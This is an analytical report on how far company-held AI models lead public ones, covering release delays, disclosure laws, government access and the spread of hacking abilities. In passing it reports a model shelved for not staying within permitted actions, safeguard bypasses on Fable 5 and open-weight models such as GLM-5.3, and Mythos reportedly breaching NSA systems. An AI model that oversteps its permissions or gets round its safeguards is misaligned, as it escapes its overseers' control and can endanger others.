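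Ord's argument about cost still applies to reinforcement learning. AI could weaken it by finding cheaper methods, and more ideas and code should help most in efficiency research. But researchers must test many of those ideas on expensive chips, so the supply of compute may limit them more as AI speeds up everything else. In the worked example, unlimited coding speed would make overall progress about 2.6 times as fast if chips were plentiful, but the shortage of chips cuts that to 1.9.

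Choosing what to work on is another possible limit. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. If that remains true, people will have to supply the main ideas, however quickly AI can test them. The 26% of research that Claude led in August may then have been the easiest part to hand over.

Some forecasts assume that no such limit will appear. Todd, as quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's data on AI-led research and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. These forecasts rely on either a share of AI-led research that was below 1% in February or a growth rate that changed only in late 2025, so a small error in the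 recent data would change their dates a lot.

McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of how fast its models are improving, including where the company stands in relation to its safety policy. He said on 5 November that it would appear "in the coming weeks".

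## How far company-held models run ahead of public ones

Much of METR's evidence for faster progress at Anthropic came from models the company had not released. This kind of lead can be measured by the delay before release and by how much more the private model can do than public ones during that delay. Recorded delays mostly range from one to six months and appear to have shortened since 2023. The capability gap is harder to measure, and it can grow even while the delay stays the same.

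### Why a new model is not ready for sale

After a model's training ends, a company needs weeks of further work before it can sell the model, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. Engineers train the model to refuse harmful requests, improve it on important tasks and build the infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run. The institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later.

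Safeguards take more work when a model is unusually capable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, calling it a "Mythos-class" model that it had made safe for general use by adding filters for biology, hacking and the development of frontier models. When a request triggers one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, around 5% of ordinary requests triggered the filters, and most of those requests were harmless. Anthropic released the model sooner by accepting these false alarms instead of spending longer making the filters more precise, so users sometimes get the older model's answer to a harmless request.

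The filter for frontier-model development also has a commercial purpose, because Anthropic doesn't want rivals to use its best model to build their own. Any public release of a model lets competitors train cheaper models on its outputs. A company can avoid this by keeping the model private, but then it earns nothing directly from the model.

Companies that restrict access to a model are deliberately delaying its wider use. If a model is good at finding security flaws, giving it first to the people who maintain important software lets them fix those flaws before attackers can use the same tool. The America First Policy Institute supports giving early access this way, but thinks it is probably widening the gap between what companies use themselves and what everyone else can use.

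### Four kinds of advantage

A company can have other advantages over its customers besides a better model. It can use a model with fewer safeguards, spend more computing power on each task, and build better software around it. The company can keep these three advantages even after it releases the model to the public.

Companies' internal models can have fewer safeguards than their public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026) report in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often do their own research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Two of Anthropic's products differ in a similar way, but to a lesser degree. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Fable customers therefore have the latest model without all of its abilities.

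More computing power can turn an unreliable model into a useful one. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a task, and each attempt produces two million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens at launch, according to Mowshowitz's companion post on its capabilities, so one attempt would cost a customer $100, excluding input. Ten attempts would cost $1,000 and raise the chance of at least one success to 97% if the attempts were independent. In practice the gain is smaller because failures often share a cause, and someone must also be able to tell which attempt worked. The developer pays only the running cost of its own chips, so it can afford many more attempts than a customer paying full price.

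The surrounding software determines what a model can see and do. Kwon and Casper note that a company may let an internal system read its private code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Staff may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, and the company can train it further on its own code. No outside product has that access. Software can matter as much as a new model, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But customers can build good tools too, so the company doesn't always have the advantage.

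Release dates measure only the first of the four, the lag before release. When a company puts its best model on sale, that lag falls to zero, but the company's staff may still get far more out of the model than anyone else.

### The recorded delays

The table gives the earliest date each model is known to have existed. If a model stayed private, the release column gives the first public model of similar or greater capability.

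| Model | Known to exist by | General release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| o3 | December 2024 | April 2025 | 4 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | Summer 2025 | – | "Months" expected |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 9 June 2026, with Fable 5 | 10–14 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |
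| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | Mid-November 2026, with GPT-6.2 Astra | At least 7 weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | August–September 2026 | November 2026, with Fable 5.2 | About 5–15 weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September–October 2026 | Not yet released | Still running |

These delays start at different points. GPT-4's delay starts when OpenAI's staff could use it, Model 3's at the end of training, and GPT-6 Astra's at a public statement about a model that already existed. Measuring every delay from the end of training would lengthen some of the recent ones, so delays may have shrunk less since GPT-4 than they appear to have. The olympiad model adds little evidence, because AI Frontiers reported only an expectation that OpenAI would hold it back for months.

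Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented history. Anthropic's staff used it widely late in its development, and METR tested an early version in March 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and gave access only to approved organisations. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to paying customers, as IBM's *Anthropic’s most hyped model, Fable 5, is finally here* (2026) reported.

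On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic not to provide Fable 5 or its restricted version, Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including the company's own foreign staff. Officials had learned that users could get around the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone in response. The department restored access for some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Ordinary customers had a Mythos-class model for three days in the 12 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

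The order named those two models and did not mention successors. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls. If so, Anthropic already had a newer model when its customers got Fable back.

A delay before release doesn't always give a company a head start, as GPT-6 Astra shows. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach the "critical" level of the company's safety policy, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, so its own staff could not make full use of the model. OpenAI began the release on 3 September, so the delay was about a month for most work. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, so ordinary customers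 still can't use the model for that.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do. A more capable model with the same fault would be even harder to release. Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If that model is at least as capable as GPT-6.1, they waited weeks rather than years for that capability, even if OpenAI never releases GPT-6.1.

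METR's list of Anthropic's unreleased models gives the clearest view of what a company may be holding back. The Indian Express reports that the list includes Models 2, 3 and 4 and an entry called "Unreleased 2022", so holding models back is not new. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3 and presumes that a stronger internal model in the Mythos 5.2 system card is Model 4.

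METR tested an early version of Model 3 and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic told METR that the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, which represented about a month of unpublished academic work. The model also came close to the maximum on a long internal task that earlier models had solved half to three-quarters of the time. The last two results come from the company's own tests, which outsiders can't repeat.

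The version that Anthropic released was weaker at AI research than the one METR had tested. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that Anthropic weakened it on purpose, to keep its estimated effect on research speed below a threshold in the company's safety policy, but he offers no direct evidence of intent. Because of this difference, the release of Fable 5.2 did not fully end the lag for AI research, even though the model is very close to Model 3.

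### From months to capability

The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the best undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier. It doesn't explain how it reached the figure or give a margin of error. Mythos Preview, the only case in the table from that period, took slightly longer than two months to reach the public. The later delays are mostly close to two months, so the estimate is reasonable as a rough average. It doesn't apply to every company, since a developer whose private model only matches a rival's public one has no lead.

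The pace of progress determines what a given lag is worth:

gap in points = points gained per year × months of lag / 12

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, a two-month lag is a gap of 2.5 points. If progress doubled to 30 points a year, the same lag would be a gap of 5 points. By Naam's rule that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points, the company's model could handle tasks 1.4 times as long as the public model's at the current rate, and twice as long at the doubled rate.

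The table below uses an invented example to show how this would look from outside the company. The company's progress doubles at month 0, and it releases each model two months after finishing it.

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's best model | 162.5 | 165 | 167.5 | 170 | 172.5 |
| Best public model | 160 | 161.25 | 162.5 | 165 | 167.5 |
| Gap | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

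For the first two months, the public model keeps improving at the old rate while the gap doubles. Someone who tracked only release delays would never see anything unusual. It might take observers much longer than two months to notice the faster public progress, because the uncertainty in a single model's ECI score is often larger than the gap. To keep the gap at 2.5 points, the company would have to cut its release delay to one month.

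By the same formula, the older delays represent smaller leads than their length suggests. Before April 2024, the pace was about 8 points a year, so GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI were worth about 4 points. At double that pace, a two-month lead would be worth nearly 3 points.

However, models improve in steps, so an average rate can badly understate the gap just after a large step. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's AECI chart that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. A gain of 8 points had previously taken roughly six months. Customers waited only nine weeks after the announcement for a model of the same class, but during that time Mythos Preview was much further ahead of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February model, than "two months ahead" suggests.

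There is now a stronger reason to expect the gap to stay wide. Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as a one-time jump, but in the Mythos 5.2 system card it said a lasting increase in the slope fits the AECI scores better. It estimated the new slope at 1.88 times the old one, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28. If Anthropic continues to take about two months to release a model, the gap between its private and public models will be nearly twice what it was at the old pace.

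### Whether companies will keep more to themselves

Developers have a new reason not to sell a model if it speeds up research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and six said it would depend, for instance on the company or on government action. On a broader question, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

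The most common reason for holding such a model back, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing it would help competitors. Ten participants mentioned limited computing power, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. One of them suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, serving customers would be the better use only if they paid more than about ten times what the computation cost. Six participants expected companies to hold models back for security, or to stop others from copying them.

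Financial pressure was the main argument for release, and it came up in 10 interviews. A startup founder pointed out that the companies have to raise "another \$20 billion every year" and show investors that revenue is growing. Holding back a good model is expensive if a rival is about to sell one that is just as good. Seven participants thought that governments might stop companies from keeping these systems to themselves. When the US government intervened in June 2026, however, it took a model off the market.

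The survey is a weak basis for a forecast. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 10 of the 25 who took part came through recommendations and professional contacts. Claude, rather than a person, sorted the transcripts by whether the participant expected internal use or release. The answers also predate Mythos Preview and all later models.

Events since then have best matched the view of those who rejected a simple choice between private and public. Revenue has mattered enough that Anthropic sells a version of its strongest models within a few months. But it blocks some of the uses it values most, including work on frontier models, and keeps the newest model for its own staff. As long as several companies have similarly capable models, each has a strong reason to keep selling. A developer that pulled far ahead would lose fewer customers by waiting and gain more from using its chips for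 research, so the delay before release would probably grow when the gap between company-held and public models mattered most.

### What developers must disclose

Almost everything known about the private models in the table came from their developers or from people the developers gave access. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require some disclosure about internal use, but most of it goes to regulators confidentially.

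In the EU, it is still uncertain whether the AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses. The Act applies to AI systems that a company "puts into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's own use. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, as well as research and testing done before a system goes into service. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of a commercial model should not count as scientific research in this sense. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* presents arguments on both sides and treats the question as open.

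The Act applies less directly to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its clause on scope mentions them only when a provider places them on the market. But its preamble treats a model as on the market once the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Connecting a model to internal tools and code would probably meet this condition. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have more specific duties. The table compares these duties with the two state laws, as Kwon and Casper described them in January 2026.

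| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information on internal use | A general description of safety processes | Confidential summary of risks every quarter | Confidential summary of risks every quarter |
| Detailed report on a model | When it goes on the market | When outsiders get access | When outsiders get access |
| Deadline for serious incidents | Applies throughout a model's life | 15 days | 72 hours |
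| Registration of developers | – | No | Yes |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's law also protects certain employees who report safety concerns, while New York's has no equivalent. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

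The state laws address internal use more directly than the EU's rules do. A large developer must review its assessment of catastrophic risks before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively," which could depend on the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. The quarterly summaries don't have to include the underlying test results, and neither law gives regulators an independent way to check them.

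Quarterly reports are also slow compared with the lag itself. If a company keeps each model private for two months and reports every three, there is a one-in-three chance that no report falls within the private period and the regulator's next summary arrives after the model is on sale. Models can also change between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system could be far more capable, but the company would not have had to disclose anything if each change was too small to matter by the company's own criteria.

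Rules that take effect at release miss some developers. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and the America First Policy Institute says the US government has no insight into its work. The federal testing framework of June 2026 is voluntary and covers models that companies plan to release. The institute wants a company to disclose any model, whatever its stage of development, as soon as it matches or beats the company's best model on the government's tests. That would solve the timing problem, but regulators would still need a way to check whether a company had run the tests and reported the results honestly. They will be able to use New York's register to identify which companies to ask, but it won't list those companies' models.

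The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated its S-1, the filing for investors that a company makes before it first sells shares to the public in the United States. The model's system card had said that it did not cross the threshold for accelerating AI research. But in the S-1, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

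## What governments hold

The public record of 2026 shows that American agencies got some company-made models early and with fewer restrictions, but depended on the companies for them and sometimes lost access. This record gives little support to the common belief that governments, especially intelligence agencies, secretly use AI far better than anything on sale.

A "government-held" system could be any of four things, and each would put a government ahead of the public in a different way.

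| Kind of system | What the government has | How far ahead of the public it could be |
|---|---|---|
| State-trained model | A model that the state built from scratch for its own use | No fixed limit |
| Adapted company model | A copy of a commercial model on a secret network, perhaps with extra training on classified data | Ahead on a few tasks, but behind in general ability once the copy is old |
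| Early access for testing | Temporary use of a model before its release | Weeks or months, but never ahead of the company |
| Access with fewer safeguards | A model that answers requests the public version refuses | Ahead only on those requests, for as long as the public version refuses them |

### Evidence for each kind

There is no public evidence that any state has trained a frontier model for its own use. States have openly funded less ambitious models, including the Falcon series, which an Abu Dhabi government research institute has released since 2023, and Apertus, which Swiss public universities released in 2025. Neither matched the best commercial models of its time.

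Anthropic supplies the US government with an adapted model called ClaudeGov. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article that relays Al Jazeera, says the US military had used Claude in classified systems. The military reportedly did so in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

A later court case partly clarified how far such a copy depends on its maker. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after deployment. The judges still held that Anthropic could influence the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory supply updates. An agency in this position controls its copy but needs the company to provide a better one. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on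 the ECI, a copy that went six months without an update would fall 7 points behind the frontier.

Extra training on classified data could make a government's copy of a company's model better than any public model at a narrow job, such as sorting intercepted messages. It would probably add little to general ability in mathematics or programming, which comes mostly from the company's much larger training.

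Official announcements confirm that the US government gets early access to some companies' models for testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI can test their models in classified environments.

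JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that, under the same agreements, the companies will give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that evaluators from across the government can find abilities that the public versions hide. This access is for testing, and an agency that wants to use a model in its daily work also needs the company's permission. A contract can forbid uses that the model would carry out, and a disagreement over such terms began the main American dispute of 2026.

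### The American record in 2026

In February, Anthropic refused a demand from Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" under two separate laws, a label it normally uses for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation lets the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their government work, so an engineer on a military project might not be able to use a model that is available to the public. Yet CNBC reported that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

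The National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that carries out electronic surveillance and protects government networks, was reportedly using Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* relays this from an Axios report based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations at the time.

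The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, citing the Wall Street Journal, also lists the NSA among the users of Anthropic's Mythos. It reports that the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 70 more companies, partly over concern about its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Officials also believed that Anthropic was short of computing power and that more users could limit the government's access.

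In May the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle. His statement confirms official interest in the model but does not establish that the NSA was using it.

An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. On 10 June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, citing unnamed sources, that agencies wanting to use Mythos still lacked clear White House direction on how to obtain it and put it on their networks.

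Two days later, the Commerce Department barred giving Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to foreign persons. On 24 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that the restrictions had cut off part of the NSA, the agency best placed to use the models. Within the previous month, the government had designed a scheme to get the best models early.

The government also influenced which models the public could use. It used its export-control powers against Fable 5. For GPT-5.6, the White House instead asked OpenAI to delay a broad launch, and the company decided to release the model in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

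Anthropic thought the case against Fable was weak. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* says the government acted on Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said other public models, including GPT-5.5, had similar problems. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic.

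Delays of this kind can give the government a lead without any secret technology, if agencies keep access to a model while ordinary customers wait. The lead lasts as long as the delay. But the June order is a poor example, because some NSA staff lost access too.

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was negotiating for "access to all the models" on the market. Unlike the spring reports about Mythos, his statement is on the record. He did not name the models the NSA was using or confirm that any developer had given the agency a model before release (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*). He also did not say which companies had joined the testing scheme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

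The courts split over the Pentagon's designations. In August a federal judge in California struck one down as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority pointed to tasks that the model had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. The majority was not persuaded by the government's continued use of ClaudeGov. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Foretek (2026) reported on 18 November in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic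 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request.

Two days later Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks Anthropic prohibits. If he is right, the US military was no longer using one of the strongest model families for some of its most important work, though it had used Claude in a war earlier that year.

### What testing access gives a government

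A government that tests a model early can learn what the model does without its usual safeguards and fix weaknesses in its own networks before the release. Testers can also help the developer, as British and American testers did when they found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters. But permission to test a model doesn't let a government use it for intelligence work, or require the company to hand over the model's parameters or explain how to train one. A company that hosts the model on its own servers can also switch it off.

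Axios reported that the UK's intelligence services have access to Mythos Preview, a restricted model, through the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The report does not establish what the services use the model for or whether they have their own copy.

The American centre is much smaller, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April the centre's new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political pressure could now alter or suppress the results, while others think closer ties could bring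 the centre more money.

A government that relies on early access to company models can get only so far ahead of the public. Suppose a company finishes a model on day 0 and gives it to the government on day 30, to trusted partners on day 60 and to the public on day 120. The government gets the model 90 days before the public, a lead of about 3.5 ECI points at the recent pace, but 30 days after the company. Its lead over the public ends on day 120 unless it has already received the next model.

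Nobody outside the scheme can check how closely the real timing resembles this example. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration finished the rules in August without disclosing the tests or the starting date. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the document was still secret on 10 September.

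The scheme also leaves out models that companies don't plan to release, and it is vague about unfinished ones. The America First Policy Institute notes that the order mentions working with developers to identify powerful "model(s) under development". It is unclear whether that lets officials test an unfinished model or only hear about it. The White House has also excluded open-weight models, ExecutiveGov reports, so officials get no early view of them through the scheme, even though nobody can recall such a model after its release. In July, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies, so one part of the government may not know what another has tested.

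A bill introduced on 10 November would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before first release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend this by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

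The America First Policy Institute thinks private models lead public ones by two months, about the length of a 60-day NSA review. If the NSA reviewed a model while the company was still preparing it for sale, customers might wait no longer than they do now, but if the review began after that work was done, the wait could double.

### What is known about China

Much less is public about the Chinese government's access to AI. Its legal powers are broad. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and rules from 2023 require a security assessment for many AI services offered to the public. We can infer from these laws what officials could ask for, but not which unreleased models they have used or how early they got them.

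The Chinese state also doesn't need special access to many of its companies' models, because several Chinese developers publish their weights. A ministry or an army unit can run these models on a closed network and retrain them on secret data without telling anyone. Axios reported that, in two security evaluations, Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, published models may already give Chinese agencies much of the hacking ability that American agencies get from restricted ones, though this would not be evidence that China secretly has a stronger model.

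We should be less confident about China than about the United States. Much of the American record became public because a company sued its government and officials talked to reporters. Both are much less likely in China, so a secret programme there would be easier to hide, and the lack of public evidence for one is weaker evidence that none exists.

### The case for a secret lead

The best argument that governments have a secret lead in AI is that intelligence agencies have had one before, in cryptography. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, devised essentially the same encryption method that three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1977 as RSA. Britain kept his work secret until 1997. In the United States, IBM and the NSA knew in the 1970s about a powerful attack on ciphers that academics did not publish until around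 1990, and IBM designed a national encryption standard to resist it.

But those leads were ideas that a few mathematicians could develop with little equipment. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A secret idea could reduce that number, but the government would still have to test it at scale, which is most of the expense.

Recent events in cryptography also suggest that agencies may be losing their old advantage. On 2 December the NSA told organizations that run national security systems to strengthen their encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA considers new discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a method that a quantum computer could use against encryption designed to resist quantum computers. But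 the NSA and two other organizations said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat.

This time companies announced the discoveries and the NSA reacted, the reverse of the public sequence in the 1970s. This does not prove that the companies found anything the NSA didn't know. An agency that already had the same method would have good reason to keep quiet, and might issue the same warning once others had found it.

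Classified data may give governments another advantage. No company can train on a spy agency's intercepts or satellite images without permission, so the best system for some intelligence tasks may well be secret. This is a reason to expect specialised tools or adapted company models, but it gives little reason to expect a secret model that writes better software than the ones on sale.

Money is another advantage for governments. The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence, and a small part of that could pay for a large training run. But that budget also covers satellites, staff and the agencies' other work, while AI companies can raise similar sums for AI alone. According to Adevărul, Anthropic raised \$81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November.

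### Why a lag is more likely

If the Wall Street Journal's account of the White House's decision on Mythos is right, officials feared that other customers would use up the computing power they needed. That would mean they were depending on Anthropic's chips for a model they considered important. They would have had little reason to worry if the government had an equally good model on its own machines.

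Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. TechSpot, which relays The Economist's report, notes that no agency has confirmed this. If it is true, it also suggests that government systems lag behind company ones, because an agency with a better hacking model of its own should have found and fixed many of those weaknesses first.

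A secret project would be hard to staff. The America First Policy Institute says that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals. American security clearances normally require citizenship, so a secret US project could not hire much of the existing talent. It would also need enough of the remaining researchers to give up company pay and publication, and to leave their jobs without attracting attention.

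Agencies can fall behind because they are slow to buy and adopt models, even when the company is willing to sell. The June confusion over Mythos may be one sign of this, and the government's own instructions suggest that it saw a problem. ExecutiveGov describes a June directive for defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their staff quickly and avoid relying too much on one supplier. In the Pentagon dispute, a disagreement over contract terms was enough to disrupt the military's use of Claude, which shows the danger of such reliance.

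None of this is conclusive, because most officials would not know about a closely guarded project and a government might act dependent to protect the secret. An invented example shows how much the evidence should matter. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that the United States has a secret frontier model. They think the government would have behaved as it did in 2026 with a probability of 30% if it had such a model and 95% if it did not. Their belief should then fall to:

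(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3%

People who think agencies are very good at hiding their abilities would use a higher figure than 30% and change their minds less. But they would stay at the original 10% only if they thought a government with its own frontier model was just as likely to behave this way as one without.

### Traces a secret model would leave

A state that trained a frontier model from scratch would have trouble hiding the physical work. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips and assume that each one costs \$40,000 with its share of the surrounding equipment and uses 1.4 kilowatts with cooling. The cluster would cost \$4 billion and draw 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes. The cost is only about 4% of annual US intelligence spending, so the budget alone does not rule out such a project. Outsiders would be more likely to notice:

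- chip orders that suppliers could not match to known customers;
- a new grid connection, power plant or cooling system at a government site;
- well-known researchers who stopped publishing and took unexplained jobs;
- agencies that lost interest in buying the best commercial models.

The last sign is the easiest to check, and in 2026 the NSA did the opposite. A secret project would also have to keep training better models after its first success. If public models kept improving at a steady pace, a state with a six-month lead would otherwise lose it in six months. Each new model would require more chips and staff, which would give someone another chance to notice.

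Official names are a poor guide to what AI systems governments hold. The US government now has a "Super Intelligence Force", and the NSA (2026) published guidance in October through its "Super Intelligence Security Center". These names reflect an executive order of 29 September that told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The NSA guidance covers AI agents that act outside their users' intentions during training and testing, and gives no sign that the agency has a superhuman system.

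Other kinds of secret system would leave far fewer traces. An agency could train a small specialised model for codebreaking or image analysis with modest equipment, or retrain an open-weight model on its own data. A company could build or adapt a model for a government under a secret contract, using publicly known data centres. It could also let an agency use an unannounced model. Kosiba refused to discuss such access, so that possibility remains open.

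A state that stole a company's model would skip most of the work of developing one and would not need a training cluster. The America First Policy Institute warns that foreign spies could steal an undisclosed model that the US government has never seen. The foreign state would immediately be level with the company and ahead of the public. Its lead over the public would shrink as the company released newer models, unless it could steal those too or use the first one to develop its own.

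## How restricted capabilities spread, and the timing of misuse

A state that stole an unreleased model would get all of its abilities at once, but very few people could do this. For everyone else who wants to do harm, the best model in existence matters less than the best one they can use without effective safeguards. GPT-6 Astra is very good at hacking, but its public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so a criminal with an ordinary subscription may get more help from a weaker model that refuses nothing.

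In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe applies this reasoning to two 2026 models. Anthropic let only approved organisations use Claude Mythos Preview. The Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June, so criminals could run it privately. Saxe expects such models to help at many stages of a criminal operation.

### Four routes to a malicious user

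General release gives malicious users access to the strongest models, but with safeguards. The developer can also watch for suspicious requests, ban accounts and fix weaknesses in its filters. British and American testers have shown that these barriers are imperfect. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies also require organisations to register for their models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

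Releasing a model's weights removes most of these barriers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filters and bans work only while the developer controls access. Training a model to refuse carries over to the downloaded copy, but users can often reverse it.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Simple methods got past the safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but government testers got similar results with other open-weight models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot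 AI's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks.

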